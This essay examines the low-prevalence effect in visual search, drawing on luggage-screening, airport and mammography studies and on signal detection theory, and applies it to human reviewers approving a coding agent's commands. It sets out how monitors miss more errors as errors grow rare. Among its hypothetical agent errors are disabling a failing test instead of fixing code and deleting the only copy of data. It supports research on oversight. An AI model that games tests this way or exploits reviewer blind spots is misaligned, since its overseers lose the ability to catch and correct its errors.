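# The low-prevalence effect in human monitoring and the oversight of improving AI agents

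## What the low-prevalence effect is and why it matters for supervising a learning agent

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people doing a visual search to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target, such as suitcases with a weapon inside. Radiology researchers raised the concern first. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, whereas laboratory studies of search usually place a target in about half of all displays. Such studies could therefore overestimate how well people search at the airport.

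Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their volunteers looked at cluttered displays that imitated X-rayed luggage and reported whether a tool was among the objects. When half the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when 1% did, they missed 30%. As tools became rarer, the volunteers also answered more quickly that there was no tool. That fits the idea that they gave up on each display sooner, though researchers still dispute how much of the effect comes from early quitting.

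Later experiments found the same pattern in tasks other than luggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, for a horizontal line among vertical ones, for road hazards, and for signs of disease in mammograms and pictures of skin. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not make people immune.

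### Watching an agent learn

Supervising an AI agent can involve a similar search. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, and a learning agent changes how it acts as it trains. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee such an agent for four hours while it learned to play Atari games. The agent used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, so it would normally have to make a mistake before learning to avoid it. The person's job was to block catastrophic mistakes. The scheme prevented all catastrophes when the class of catastrophes was simple. To save labour, Saunders and colleagues also trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene. Even so, they concluded that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

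This approach is generally called learning from interventions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a human supervisor who watches the agent perform its task and overrides its actions when necessary. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two later methods. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, and HIL-SERL stores the human's corrective actions for the agent to learn from. Under RLIF, an action that draws no intervention draws no penalty. A program that imitates the supervisor will also learn that the actions the supervisor let pass were acceptable.

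Outside the laboratory, many organisations depend on human judgment of this kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to judge a flexible agent's actions while it runs, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take, and reviewing only its outputs does not reliably catch its errors.

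Suppose a software company is training a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands. A human reviewer sees each command before it runs and can allow or stop it. Most commands are harmless, such as listing files or running tests. Occasionally the agent proposes to delete a folder that holds the only copy of some data, or to disable a failing test instead of fixing the code. Real systems offer similar choices. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), an overseer program either allows a coding agent's proposed action, withholds it and sends back corrective feedback, or suspends work until a human supplies missing information or authorisation.

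An error here is any command that a fully informed reviewer would have stopped. We specify a fully informed reviewer because if the actual reviewer's verdict defined an error, the reviewer could never miss one. An intervention is when the reviewer stops or rejects a command. An approval is any reviewed command that the reviewer lets through, whether by clicking a button or by doing nothing.

Prevalence also depends on the unit being reviewed. If 1% of the agent's commands are errors and errors occur independently, about 40% of 50-command sessions will contain at least one error. The reviewer's target is therefore much less rare when they judge whole sessions instead of single commands.

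When a reviewer doesn't respond, it is harder to tell what they noticed than when they click. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which is noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to act on it. A reviewer can notice an error and still let it pass. *MILE* (2025), a robotics paper, builds this into a mathematical model of the supervisor. In the model, people are more likely to step in the more they value their own choice of action over the one they expect from the robot, but this difference has to outweigh the effort of stepping in. When that effort is high, people let mediocre actions pass.

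The timing of an intervention can also mislead. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real intervention data and found that the quality of the agent's action at a given moment barely distinguished the points where people took over from those where they did not. People tended to take over after a stretch in which progress had stalled or reversed. The command a reviewer objects to may therefore be harmless, and the reviewer may have approved the one that caused the trouble some time earlier.

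### The four outcomes of a review

Leaving those complications aside, each command is either an error or acceptable, and the reviewer either stops it or lets it through. The table counts these four outcomes for 1,000 commands at three stages of the coding agent's training. For illustration, it uses the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured for tools in luggage, though nobody has shown that code reviewers would miss errors at the same rates. The false alarm counts are invented.

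| Outcome per 1,000 commands | Early: 50% errors | Middle: 10% errors | Late: 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch (error stopped) | 465 | 84 | 7 |
| Miss (error approved) | 35 | 16 | 3 |
| False alarm (acceptable command stopped) | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Correct approval (acceptable command let through) | 460 | 873 | 981 |

The miss rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer lets through, and the catch rate is the share that the reviewer catches. In the late stage, the miss rate is 3 out of 10 and the catch rate is 7 out of 10. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable commands that the reviewer wrongly flags, and it falls from 8% in the early stage to about 0.9% in the late stage.

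In one sense, the late reviewer has not become worse at the job. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such yes-or-no judgments, makes this precise by splitting performance into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell errors from acceptable commands. Criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before calling something an error. A reviewer with a conservative criterion demands a lot of evidence, and so raises few false alarms but misses more errors. A liberal criterion, such as stopping every command that looks slightly odd, has the opposite effect.

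Both can be worked out from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

sensitivity (d-prime) = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of about 2.9 at all three stages (the false alarms were chosen to keep it constant). The criterion rises from roughly 0, which is neutral, to 0.4 and then 0.9. The reviewer can tell good commands from bad ones as well as before, but needs stronger evidence to call a command bad.

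Shifting the criterion makes some sense. Had the reviewer kept the early criterion into the late stage, they would have caught about 9 of the 10 errors instead of 7, but they would also have stopped about 79 acceptable commands instead of 9. Someone who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would accept the extra misses. But a missed error, such as a command that deletes a database, may do far more harm than a false alarm that causes a minute's delay.

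Real searchers seem to behave much like this invented one. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence and prevalence near 50%, drawn from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion more conservative by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the average change in sensitivity was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The criterion shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished.

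Research on AI oversight has begun to use the same framework. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for measuring the criterion separately because the usual measures, such as people's accuracy or their rate of agreement with the AI, do not show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence its users demand.

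### The prediction

If people who review agents behave like people who search luggage, they will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as training makes those errors rarer. Rarity alone should cause this drop, even if the late errors look just like the early ones and the reviewer is as skilled and well rested as before.

The errors will probably change in kind as well as frequency. Training is likely to remove blatant mistakes sooner than subtle ones, which are harder to see at any prevalence. A falling catch rate could therefore come from lower sensitivity, a more conservative criterion, or both. A test of the prediction has to hold the difficulty of the errors fixed while their frequency changes. The prediction could also be wrong, since in some experiments people who saw fewer bad cases began to count more things as bad.

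In the luggage experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner set the prevalence, and their volunteers could not change it. The company's reviewer helps lower the agent's error rate, because the agent learns from the interventions. Stopping an error can make the agent less likely to repeat that kind of error, while a missed error goes uncorrected and may even count as an example of good behaviour. If the prediction is right, successful oversight gradually makes later oversight less effective, and the remaining errors will tend to be the kinds that this reviewer overlooks.

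### Three rates that are easy to confuse

As the agent improves, fewer errors can get through even though the reviewer misses a larger share of them. The escaped error rate is the number of errors let through as a share of everything reviewed, or prevalence multiplied by the miss rate. Between the middle and late stages of the table, the miss rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 30%, but the escaped error rate falls from 1.6% to 0.3% because the agent makes far fewer errors.

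The agent now makes a tenth as many errors per command, though, while about a fifth as many escape. Had the miss rate stayed at 16%, the escaped error rate would have dropped to 0.16%. This could matter a good deal if the company responds to the improvement by using the agent more. The reviewer misses 16 errors a day when the middle-stage agent runs 1,000 commands, and would miss 30 a day if the late-stage agent ran 10,000.

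The company can't observe the miss rate or the escaped error rate directly, since both depend on errors that nobody flagged. It sees only the reported error rate, which is the share of commands the reviewer stopped. In the table, that is 11.1% in the middle stage and 1.6% in the late one. Both figures are higher than the true error rates of 10% and 1% because they include false alarms. If a manager rechecks every intervention and removes the false alarms, the reported rates fall to 8.4% and 0.7%, which are too low. The agent then appears to have improved twelvefold rather than tenfold, because the reviewer missed a larger share of its errors in the late stage.

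Measuring the amount of review can't replace measuring these rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses reports of agents that produce large volumes of code subject to human approval, and points out that no one can tell from the volume how closely the code was reviewed, how many defects got through, or whether the review changed any decisions.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could have exposed the faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which participants missed small but consequential errors when they saw a standard display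 of the agent's steps. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

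## Judging how steeply misses rise: laboratory, baggage screening and radiology evidence

Predicting how many errors a reviewer will miss requires knowing how the miss rate changes with prevalence. The luggage experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured miss rates at 50%, 10% and 1% prevalence. Plotted against prevalence on a logarithmic scale, the miss rates lie close to a straight line, rising by about 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence.

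Misses rise more steeply in other searches. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among misshapen Ls. Each student saw 27 displays with a T in each condition, mixed with 27 displays without one at 50% prevalence and 243 at 10%. The students' average score, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, fell from 0.56 at 50% prevalence to 0.40 at 10%. False alarms seldom increase when targets become rarer, so the catch rate probably fell by at least 16 points over this fivefold drop in prevalence. In the luggage experiment, it fell by 9 points over a drop of the same size.

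People also differ greatly in how many targets they miss. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which 40 people searched for rare targets. Three found none and eight found them all. Luck would explain part of that spread if each person saw only a few targets, but an average curve may still describe an individual reviewer badly.

### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

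Laboratory studies rarely test prevalence below 1%, because at 0.1% a volunteer has to inspect about 1,000 displays to see a single target. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using records from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for contraband. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials. The game had 78 types of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these items 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

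Mitroff and Biggs found that a logarithmic relationship fitted the item types well:

catch rate = a + b × log(frequency of the item type)

With logarithms to base 10, b is the number of percentage points the catch rate loses for each tenfold drop in frequency. The adjusted R² was 0.92, so an item's frequency accounted statistically for about 92% of the variation in how often players found it. The formula can't hold at extremely low frequencies, where it would predict a catch rate below zero.

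Misses rose much more steeply in the game than in the luggage experiment. Even if the rare items were a hundred times rarer than the common ones, a difference of 65 points means a rise of more than 30 points for each tenfold drop in frequency. Some of that rise may have little to do with rarity. Mitroff and Biggs used records from a commercial game and did not set the frequencies themselves, so the rare items may also have been harder to see. Players also had less practice at recognising them, but that is itself a result of rarity and would affect people at work too. The stakes also differ, since a player who misses an item in a phone game loses very little.

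The game also shows that the frequency of each type of illegal item matters, as well as the overall share of bags containing one. Thirty item types that each appear in just under 0.15% of bags could together appear in as many as 4.5%. A player could then see rare items fairly regularly but almost never see any particular one. Mitroff gives a medical parallel in the Association for Psychological Science's summary. Cancer is present in roughly 0.5 to 1% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays), but a given sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases, according to Mitroff and Biggs.

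An agent's errors also come in types. Suppose that 1% of a coding agent's commands are errors, that most of these disable a failing test, and that one command in 10,000 exposes a password. If the miss rate depends on how common each type is, a manager who reads the miss rate for 1% off the curve will greatly overestimate the reviewer's chance of catching the exposed password. How people sort errors into types is less clear. A reviewer who thinks of both as "commands that break a rule" might stay alert to the rare one because the common one appears often. Mitroff did not claim to know why the players missed rare items, but in Medical Xpress (2013) he asked whether people become attuned to frequent items at the expense of others.

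### Trained screeners and practising radiologists

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the effect persists among professionals, who have more training and more at stake than game players and students. The participants were 125 officers taking their final evaluation after training. They searched simulated bags in several blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the officers learned after each answer whether they were right. They caught a larger share of the threats in the fourth block.

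Training does not eliminate the effect. The experiment is less useful for measuring the effect's size, because the officers got feedback in the high-prevalence block but not in the first three blocks, and had also had more practice by then. They were also new to the job, so their results are weak evidence about people with years of experience.

Covert tests at real airports have produced far higher miss rates. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mention an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, and Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the miss rate is due to rarity and how much to difficulty, because nobody ran the same tests with common threats and undercover testers have every reason to hide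 things well.

The best test on experienced professionals is in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, who had between 5 and 30 years of experience. Fifty mammograms came from women with confirmed cancers, and fifty from women who stayed clear for at least two years afterwards. Each planted case had an invented name, and only one radiologist read it. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the cases showed cancer.

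The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though chance could explain that difference. Signal detection formulas applied to these rates give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists required more evidence in the clinic. Estimated sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8, but with 50 cases of each kind, chance could explain that difference too.

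Most of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The miss rates are less certain than the difference between them. Fifteen misses out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 44%. Other radiologists had also originally read some of the 50 mammograms as normal, and the cancers in those became obvious only in hindsight, so the 50 cancers were probably harder to find than usual.

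Evans and colleagues could not change prevalence without also changing the setting. Radiologists would notice immediately if half the patients in a real clinic had cancer, and having them read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory would cost too much. They therefore compared low prevalence in the clinic with high prevalence in the laboratory. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health depends on them.

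Setting does matter, however. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' original clinical decisions with their readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory, where a higher share of the cases were abnormal. On average they performed better in the clinic. The measure combined catches and false alarms, so a radiologist could score better while missing more cancers, and the result need not conflict with Evans and colleagues' finding. If working in a laboratory makes radiologists worse, the gap Evans and colleagues found may understate the effect of rarity. Since both studies changed setting and prevalence at once, we can't tell from either how much each change contributed.

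Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, removed this difficulty by running both conditions in the laboratory. Their participants searched mammograms for a cancer they had been shown in advance, and they too missed a larger share when it was rare. The evidence from Evans and colleagues is still valuable because their study included a real clinic.

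### Radiologists whose accuracy did not change

In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) had radiologists read chest X-rays at several prevalence levels from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. The line from the luggage experiment would predict a rise of about 15 points in the miss rate as prevalence fell across that range.

The explanation may lie in how they measured accuracy. Readers rated their confidence that each image showed an abnormality. Researchers can use such ratings to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a reader who always rates abnormal images higher than normal ones. It does not depend on how confident a reader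 must be before reporting an abnormality.

A reader's miss rate can therefore rise while their AUC stays the same. In the invented coding-agent example, the reviewer missed a growing share of errors while their AUC stayed at about 0.98. Evans and colleagues report that Gur and colleagues reanalysed their own data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that would fit such a shift.

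So the 2003 experiment is good evidence that rarity did not make radiologists much worse at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones, but weak evidence about how many abnormalities they would miss in practice, where they must either call a patient back or do nothing. It also tested no prevalence below 2%, which is several times the prevalence in cancer screening.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. They divided the radiologists into three groups and gave each group different information about how many abnormal images to expect. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade report on the experiment, those told to expect more abnormalities searched more. But the radiologists did not raise more false alarms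 when they expected many, or miss more when they expected few.

This counts against the idea that believing targets to be rare is enough to cause misses. It doesn't show whether experiencing rarity causes them, because half of the images were abnormal whatever the radiologists had been told. Hearing that abnormalities are uncommon is different from reading hundreds of normal images in a row. The radiologists also may not have believed the instructions for long, and Reed and colleagues acknowledged that the radiologists' actual expectations might have differed from the stated ones.

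### Rarity and time on task

A reviewer might also miss errors because they have been working for too long. Psychologists call this fall in detection over a session the "vigilance decrement". Researchers first documented it among radar operators in the Second World War, whose detection of aircraft and submarines dropped after 30 to 45 minutes. Time on task and rarity are easy to confuse because people who watch for hours are usually watching for something rare, but either can cause misses without the other. For example, a rested reviewer can miss rare errors in the first five minutes of a shift.

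The material also differs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, which a person could miss by looking away. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of time on task in a real screening service, a randomised trial covering 1.19 million women at 46 breast screening centres in England. Two readers examined every mammogram, in batches of around 35 women. They worked through half the batches in the same order as each other and the other half in opposite orders. If readers missed more cancers towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should have helped, because at least one reader would be fresh for each woman. The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women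 with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, which is not a significant difference.

Individual readers also didn't find fewer cancers as a batch went on, but they did become less willing to call women back for further tests. The share they recalled fell from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth.

In the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial's data to study longer sessions, in which readers examined the mammograms of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over that stretch, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55. Readers became faster and more conservative, much as people do when targets are rare, but the share of cancers they caught did not measurably change.

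Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is possible because British readers begin a session by recalling women on faint signs. At that point they recall more than four women in every 100, although only about one has cancer. If they then require slightly more evidence, they lose mostly false alarms. Readers who are already strict have fewer false alarms to lose, so the same shift makes them miss more cancers. That could be why a Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 women in a session, detection fell by about 5% and false alarms by about 19%. The study was not randomised, however, so radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, or high-risk women may have tended to come first.

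A study of screeners at an international airport, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, had similarly mixed results. One group worked for the usual 20 minutes, while another worked for up to 60 and could take a break. Both groups caught about the same share of simulated threats, but performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate.

None of this tests the low-prevalence effect, because cancer was rare throughout each batch and the trial had no condition in which it was common. The catch rate could have stayed steady over 200 women even if the rarity of cancer made readers miss many cases throughout. The trial does give a rough idea of the overall miss rate. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years, or about 19% of the total. Some of those 2,046 would have grown after the screening and been impossible to see at the time.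 Two readers had also examined each woman's images, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 30% that single readers missed in the hospital where Evans and colleagues planted their cases.

### Putting the points on one curve

Three of these studies measured miss rates at clearly different target frequencies, and the table puts their results on the same scale. The last column gives the average rise in the miss rate per tenfold drop in target frequency.

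| Study and searchers | Misses when targets are common | Misses when targets are rare | Rise per tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner: volunteers, simulated luggage | 7% at 50% | 30% at 1% | about 14 points |
| Evans and colleagues: radiologists, mammograms | 12% at 50% | 30% at about 1% | about 11 points |
| Mitroff and Biggs: players, simulated luggage | 8% for item types above 1% | 73% for item types below 0.15% | over 30 points, if the groups are at most a hundredfold apart |

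There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Studies have found this in volunteers, newly trained screeners and experienced radiologists, and Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis found the accompanying shift in criterion across dozens of comparisons.

How steeply misses rise as targets become rarer is much less certain, and in some conditions the slope may be close to zero. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe had 803 users of a medical image-labelling app judge whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback after each answer, people missed more melanomas when 20% of the pictures showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, they missed fewer at 20%, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A reviewer's slope therefore depends on working conditions as well as on the prevalence of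 errors, and can't be taken from a curve measured on another task.

A well-trained agent may make errors less than 1% of the time, and there is little reliable evidence on how often people miss targets that rare. The game provides plenty of data at such rates, but its players were amateurs and its rare items may have been unusually hard to spot. Evans and colleagues tested radiologists at a cancer prevalence of about 1%. At the natural rate of 0.3%, the radiologists would have had to read nearly 17,000 mammograms to meet 50 cancers, and the researchers would have needed to know already whether each mammogram showed cancer.

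Estimating the miss rate when one action in 1,000 is an error requires extrapolating beyond the data. The slope from the radiologists gives a miss rate of about 41%, and the slope from the luggage volunteers gives about 44%. Players of the game missed 73% of items rarer than 0.15%. Reviewers who start out as willing to flag problems as the British mammogram readers might miss considerably fewer errors than any of these figures suggest.

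## Finding out why reviewers miss rare targets, and when the effect weakens or reverses

How closely a reviewer follows any of these curves depends on why people miss rare targets. Psychologists have proposed several causes, which call for different responses. For example, letting reviewers undo a decision helps someone who clicks "approve" too quickly, but not someone who never scrolled down to the faulty line. The causes should also produce different patterns in a log of reviews.

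### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Suppose the coding agent submits a 400-line change. The reviewer has to judge each line they look at and decide when they have looked enough. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that rarity alters both decisions. In their model, people searching for rare targets need more evidence before they call an item a target (a more conservative criterion), and they give up sooner when they have found nothing (a lower quitting threshold).

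A simpler explanation is that people speed up their most frequent answer and make mistakes because they hurry. When targets are rare, that answer is "no target", so this explanation and the two-threshold model both predict fast "no" answers and many misses. Wolfe and Van Wert distinguished the two by making targets very common. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people answered "yes" almost every time, but their "yes" answers did not speed up. Their rare "no" answers became much slower, as if people were reluctant to stop searching. False alarms also rose, which fits a more liberal criterion for answering "yes".

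In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the speed of "no" answers followed the wave, while sensitivity and the time people took to report a target stayed the same. People evidently adjust even when prevalence changes gradually, as an agent's error rate often will during training.

If a manager rechecks a reviewer's interventions and finds that the reviewer now almost never stops an acceptable command, the reviewer could have become more skilled, or could equally have adopted a more conservative criterion that lets borderline errors through. Early quitting shows up as faster approvals, but reviewers also get faster as they learn the code, so the manager would have to compare changes of similar length and difficulty to detect it.

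Besides rarity, finding targets quickly can make people stop searching early. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked people's eyes and controlled how soon they found a target by adding it to the display partway through a search. When targets appeared early, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment, a reduction of 25%. They also looked at fewer items than people whose targets appeared later. A reviewer who learns how long to search from an agent's early, blatant errors may later stop too soon to find subtler ones.

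### Hasty key presses

Someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may answer "no" again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), tested how many misses are slips of this kind. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

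At 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, people who couldn't correct their responses missed 10%, 19% and 31% of tools, respectively. Those who could correct them missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a rise that could be due to chance. Before their corrections, they had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about as many as the other group. They had therefore seen many of the tools they first missed but pressed the wrong key. About 94% of all corrections turned a miss into a catch. Even people who couldn't correct their responses slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake.

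Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Each group had only ten people, each of whom saw about 20 tools in the rarest condition, and even after correction the miss rate more than doubled when tools were rare.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. According to Caruso and colleagues, their methods closely resembled those of a 2007 experiment in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. The difference in material could explain the disagreement. People can easily recognise a hammer in a photograph a moment after answering, but they may never recognise a knife among the overlapping shapes in an X-ray.

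Later experiments also suggest that slips are not the only cause. The effect appears in tasks where people press a key only when they see a target, so they have no "no" key to press by mistake. Slips may still matter for reviewers who quickly approve short, familiar commands. A company could find out by giving reviewers a few seconds to withdraw an approval before the command runs. If they use the option often, and mostly to stop real errors, haste accounts for some of the misses. A reviewer who reads a difficult change for ten minutes and fails to understand it will not think to withdraw the approval.

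### Errors that nobody looks at

Eye tracking can separate targets that people never look at from those they look at and reject. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Peltier and Becker in which targets appeared in 10% of displays. In 76% of the misses, the person had never looked at the target. In the other 24%, they had looked at it but failed to report it.

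People might never look at a target because they quit searching too early. Hout and colleagues (2015) removed this possibility by showing items in rapid succession, so that people could not end a search early. Becker and colleagues report that people still missed rare targets more often. Hout and colleagues also tracked people's eyes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this and a similar study, people took longer to first look at a rare target, took longer to identify it once they did, and more often mistook it for a distractor.

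Becker and colleagues used moving displays to test the role of early quitting in the low-prevalence effect. Participants looked for a letter T or L among similar shapes. Some saw 240 still displays, each of which stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever the person answered. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with new ones entering as old ones left, and pressed a key only when they saw a target. The moving version had no separate displays to give up on, so the effect should have been smaller there if early quitting caused most of it.

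The drop in detection at low prevalence was about the same for still and moving shapes. Across both versions, people caught 48.4% of targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. In a second experiment, people looked for Ts and Ls together. One letter appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, so half of all displays contained a target. People caught 41.4% of the common letter and 36.8% of the rare one. A general readiness to give up can't easily explain this difference, because each person was looking for both letters in the same displays. The result supports the idea that a reviewer who regularly catches common errors can still miss a rare type.

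Becker and colleagues favour an explanation based on how attention selects items to examine. On this account, people take in the whole scene at once and roughly register how much each item stands out and how closely it resembles the target. They then examine only the items that rate highly enough, a cutoff psychologists call an activation threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises and fewer items qualify. In a still display, the search then ends sooner because there is less to examine, so early quitting would result from poorer selection rather than being a separate cause of misses. In a moving display, people examine fewer of the items that drift past.

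The experiments don't establish this mechanism directly. They ran online without eye tracking, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some participants might have "quit" the moving displays by looking away from the screen. The drop was also small, at about five points, though prevalence fell only fourfold.

To find out where reviewers look, a company could log which files they open and how far they scroll. The log would show whether the faulty line was ever on their screen, though not whether they read it. This is particularly useful when reviewers watch a live stream of actions and approve by doing nothing, because there are no response times to check for signs that they stopped paying attention.

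### Wandering attention

Dewis and colleagues proposed mind wandering as a cause, which earlier research had largely ignored. Their participants looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, at a prevalence of either 10% or 50%. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and particularly likely to miss rare targets. A statistical model of the misses that included only mind wandering did as well as or better than models that also included prevalence.

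They did not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and their caution was justified. Their best-fitting model of the misses contained no link between rarity and mind wandering, and without that link, rarity could not cause misses by making people's minds wander. A separate estimate did show the link on displays with a target, but not clearly on displays without one. Only 60 people remained in the analysis, 27 of them in the low-prevalence group. People also reported their state of mind after answering, so someone who suspected they had missed a target might have been more willing to say their mind had wandered.

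If mind wandering does matter, a company could not detect it by looking for faster approvals. Participants took slightly longer to answer "no target" when their minds had wandered, whereas rare targets made those answers faster. These effects could partly cancel out in a review log, so a steady average approval time would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

### Why missing rare errors can be the accurate choice

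As the coding example showed, a reviewer who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept a higher miss rate when errors are rare, so not every miss is a lapse. Signal detection theory gives the ideal size of this increase.

Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious each command looks can be written as a score. Acceptable commands average 0 and errors average d′, the reviewer's sensitivity. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer stops every command that scores above some cut-off.

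A command with score x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from the errors as from the acceptable commands. To find the odds that it really is an error, multiply this by the odds before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), where p is prevalence. A reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad should stop the command when the result exceeds 1, because it is then more likely to be an error than not. Solving for x gives the ideal cut-off:

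cut-off = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a sensitivity of 2 and 50% prevalence, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 1, halfway between the two averages. An ideal reviewer misses the 16% of errors that score below it. At 10% prevalence, the cut-off rises to 2.1, just above the average score of an error, and the ideal reviewer misses 54% of errors. At 1% prevalence, the cut-off rises to 3.3 and the ideal reviewer misses 90% of errors.

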